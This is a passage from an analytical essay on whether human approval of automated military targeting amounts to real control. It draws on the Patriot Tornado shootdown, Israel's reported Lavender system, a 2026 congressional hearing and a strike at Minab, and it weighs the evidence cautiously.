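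According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the system used by the crew that fired on the Tornado classified the approaching aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile, which appeared to be heading toward them. The system sent an electronic identification request, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defense.

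The battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that could have identified the Tornado. The rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, since they covered many types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. According to the inquiry, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment had probably kept it from answering, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited.

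It might have helped if the screen had displayed the line "matches the general missile profile; no reply to identification request; no link to headquarters." This would have shown the crew that the label was based on a loose rule and a missing reply. But they had a minute to act, believed that a missile was about to hit them, and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, so training on false alarms might have helped more than extra text.

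In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reviewing Patriot's performance counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the system was right about aircraft 99.99 percent of the time would be unlikely to expect so many false alarms.

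The task force called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between air-defense units. It also called for more operator involvement and control, which it expected to require changes to software, displays and training. Progress was uneven. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the U.S. Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training and human supervision still needed much more attention.

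The shootdowns and the Minab strike needed different remedies. Central Command's staff relied on a faulty record but had days to review the whole target list, so information about the record's provenance could have helped them. The Patriot crew had a minute to act, under faulty rules, when it appeared to be under attack. Provenance would have been too much for the crew to take in, and tighter rules and a working link to headquarters would have helped more. In both cases, the people who approved the attack saw a label but not how weak its basis was.

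### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine described Lavender, an Israeli target-recommendation system that reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The report relied mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, often only to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The magazine had already reported on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack.

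The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the army's own rules. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because they cannot inspect the system or its records.

If the officers' account is accurate, their check would have caught few errors other than women mistakenly marked as targets. Their 20 seconds was less than the 25 seconds Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave students to choose between two vehicles. Even with a fuller explanation, the officers could not have verified a target in that time. If the army's account is accurate, what matters is what analysts saw during their independent check and how often they rejected a target. The army has not published this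 information.

### Whether an approval step shows control

These cases were part of the background to a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, who said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and cited Ukraine as an example of AI cutting decision time from hours to minutes.

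Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that when AI speeds up the steps leading to a strike, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow appropriate human judgment, but a log of approvals cannot show how much judgment went into each one.

The reporting on Minab supports their point. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. That may have been true at Minab, where the target reportedly passed through several human reviews. The reviewers had the authority to reject it but, according to Bloomberg, had no reason to.

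However, the witnesses offered arguments and examples, not measurements. A quick approval does not prove that control is absent, because an officer may approve a target in seconds after colleagues spent a week verifying it. To tell whether quick approvals reflect control, an armed force would need to record how long reviewers looked, which evidence they opened, and how often they rejected or changed recommendations. If reviewers rejected nothing in 1,000 cases, the review would deserve suspicion unless tests with planted errors showed that they could catch them.

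Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it depends on statistical inference, how it fails in particular conditions, and whether people can audit its decisions afterward. He said that small changes in a statistical system's input can change its output substantially, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether a bad recommendation came from the data, the model or the person who set the priorities.

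### Why one incident cannot settle the causes

Even with a complete record, investigators would struggle to divide the blame for Minab among the old classification, the unconnected note, the rush, the cuts and the reliance on Maven. A civilian-harm team might have spotted the playground even without an alert, or it might have worked from the same database and missed it. Because all these conditions were present at once, the incident cannot show which change would have saved the school.

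The sources also have interests to protect. Officials may prefer to blame the software, the company to blame the data, and opponents of the staff cuts to blame the cuts. Their accounts may still be correct, but several rest on one or two unnamed people. Reports that repeat Bloomberg or CNN add no independent confirmation. The official inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns are stronger evidence because investigators had access to the equipment and crews and put their findings on record.

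The 2019 note may have stood out less before the strike than it does in hindsight. Analysts may have logged hundreds of similar remarks about sites that were still military, and a staff that stopped for every one could never have finished its list. Nobody has published the number of such remarks, or the number of errors that reviewers caught before the attack. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell from the strike how often Maven's users accept bad targets, or whether they do so more often than planners without it.

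If the officials' account is right, the Minab strike shows that several stages of human review are not always enough to keep an outdated record from causing a fatal strike. To find out whether seeing the age and origin of each record would help teams catch outdated ones, the Pentagon could run the deliberate-error test described earlier with the original target list and show this information to half the teams.
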